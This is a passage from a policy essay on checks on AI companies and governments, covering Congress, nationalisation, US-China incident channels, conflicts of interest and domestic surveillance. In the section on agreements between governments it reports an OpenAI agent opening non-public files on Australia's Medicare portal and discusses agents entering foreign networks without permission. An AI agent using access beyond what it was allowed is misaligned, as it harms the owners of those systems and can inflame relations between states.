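The judge is a real safeguard against the kind of treatment Anthropic received in June, when Lutnick gave the company about 90 minutes. But the list of dangers is narrow. It doesn't cover a government using a model to track its critics, or a company using its own model to manipulate an election. The bill would also remove another check by overriding some state laws on evaluation and incident reporting. States do use their powers. On 16 November, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, though the company calls the suit unfair.

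### A new Congress

Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. Neither inquiry needs the president's signature, but to pass a law over a veto, Democrats would need about 30 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. They also need four Republicans to end debate on most bills in the Senate.

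Some Republicans may support an AI safety law. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican, joined two Democrats in publishing an outline for one, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is losing its Republican support. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to require more incident reporting, and audits when AI systems help build their successors, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

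Congress can obtain information without passing a law. In November the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had shipped by then. Neither Nvidia nor the department had volunteered that figure.

Trump has made such inquiries harder. On 20 November he ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their government work and to coordinate "appropriate responses" with it (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding*). Contractors must withhold any communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and its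 eligibility for new ones. Agencies must consider these penalties, but they are not automatic (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*).

The order covers AI companies that sell to the Pentagon. If a congressional committee asked OpenAI how the military uses its models, the White House would hear about the request and could tell the company what to leave out of its answer. OpenAI could afford to lose its Pentagon work and answer Congress anyway, but it would be much more wary of upsetting an administration that controls export licences. Courts can still enforce a subpoena, since executive privilege has limits, but such cases can take years.

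### Public ownership

A government that owned a frontier AI company could order it to do anything the law allowed. The price alone makes full nationalisation unlikely. The Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, and at their November valuations Anthropic and OpenAI would together cost about $3.25 trillion, more than twice the administration's $1.45 trillion defence request for 2027. A president would also need authority from Congress. The Supreme Court made Harry Truman return the steel mills he seized during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

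Partial measures are more realistic. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This infrastructure would let the state run models on its own machines without becoming a developer. The $46 billion is over twice what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in nine months, but about 6 per cent of the four largest builders' capital spending this year. The request was part of a special budget package that by early December appeared to have no way forward, according to Defense Daily.

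The Pentagon also buys shares in private companies. A Senate panel wants an oversight board and regular briefings on these stakes (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). A stake could give officials information about a company, as China's state fund presumably gets from DeepSeek. But the government would also profit when the company sells more, which could conflict with its role as a regulator.

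Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes public control of AI companies without public ownership. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Workers and the public would have representatives on each company's board, and executives would certify safety under penalty of perjury. A company could own AI systems or AI infrastructure but not both, and could not also run a search engine or social network. Taken literally, this would break up Google and Meta. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill and does not define "AI company".

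Her plan would reduce the companies' power more than any other proposal here, but it would also let a majority in Congress threaten a company's charter because it disliked the company's politics. The risk is worse under full nationalisation, because the president could use the best models without asking anyone outside the government. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon in a way that a state laboratory could not have. The Pentagon still got what it wanted, but the refusal made the public aware of what the Pentagon was asking for.

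### Agreements between governments

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, so a company's failure to control its agent became a foreign government's problem. Australia can investigate an intrusion into its own system, but OpenAI holds the records of what the agent was doing and why. Australia must either trust the company's account or ask Washington for help. Australia is not a party to the White House accord, which asks companies to prevent this kind of access, and it has no right to see an auditor's report. It also needs good relations with OpenAI, because the company gave it and other governments special access to its cyber tools in June.

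When a company's AI agent enters a foreign network without permission, the incident is embarrassing between allies but could be dangerous between rivals. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing would have to work out whether it was a software failure or an American attack. They might not believe the company, particularly if they already saw it as part of a national security project.

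This is the best argument for talks between the United States and China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel is much less demanding than Amodei's plan because neither side has to slow down or admit inspectors. But it works only if someone reports the incident, and the company may discover it weeks before its government does.

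Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, urged caution in November about "what information you are able to expect in return". Her caution is reasonable, since explaining how an agent broke in could teach the other side how to do it. But saying which systems the agent entered, when it entered them, and whether it has stopped would reveal much less and would probably be enough to calm a crisis.

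A broader treaty would need a way to catch cheating. Chips and data centres are large enough for inspectors to count, but inspectors could not easily tell from outside whether a data centre was training a weapons model or a customer service agent. An agreement among the leading states could also protect their position by letting the few permitted developers sell to everyone else on terms that the buyers had no part in writing.

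### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who could check the companies have ties to them. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on new technology. They included Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's then chief product officer. Officials also join the companies; Broadband Breakfast reports that Zier was deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary before she joined OpenAI. A government that hired nobody from the industry would understand it even less. But an official may go easy on a future employer, or an executive in uniform may recommend what the company sells. Disclosure, recusal and a waiting period between jobs would reduce these risks without ending the exchange of expertise.

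Money creates similar problems. Dozens of AI-focused defence firms spent over $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and their spending has risen by more than 60 per cent in a year, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. That is a small sum compared with the contracts at stake. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chips. The inquiry is not evidence that he did anything wrong. But Lutnick can take a model offline worldwide and license chip exports to China, so the public needs to know what he and his family own.

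Nvidia is the clearest recent case of political involvement in a company's affairs. Jensen Huang, who had signed the accord for Nvidia, resigned as chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed its directors to do so, according to Lau and colleagues. This pressure matters because an independent board committee is supposed to be the accord's final check on a company.

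Foreign governments hold stakes as well. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, has invested in OpenAI. Small stakes rarely give investors control, but a company that expects to need more money may hesitate to offend them. An American company that cut off a Gulf government for using its model against dissidents could lose a customer, a data centre site and a source of capital at once.

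### Misuse at home

Most of these checks depend on one side being trustworthy. Government testing can catch a careless company, but it offers little protection if the government wants to spy on its own citizens. A company's usage policy can obstruct such a government, but it binds customers and not the company. If executives used an unreleased model to monitor journalists or influence voters, they would breach no contract, and the accord's auditor might see only the systems the company chose to show.

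AI makes both kinds of abuse easier to hide. A surveillance programme run by a dozen staff with a capable model has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one that needed thousands of analysts.

Someone outside both the company and the executive branch therefore needs access to the records. The Senate draft would make the military keep the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Congress could require a similar log whenever an agency uses AI to search information about Americans, and let judges and inspectors general examine it. It could also require the companies to log their own staff's use of unreleased models, and protect employees who report abuse. The logs would have to be hard to alter, and most could be kept from the public. Officials might still break the law, but they would have to involve more people to falsify the records or persuade the inspectors to keep quiet.
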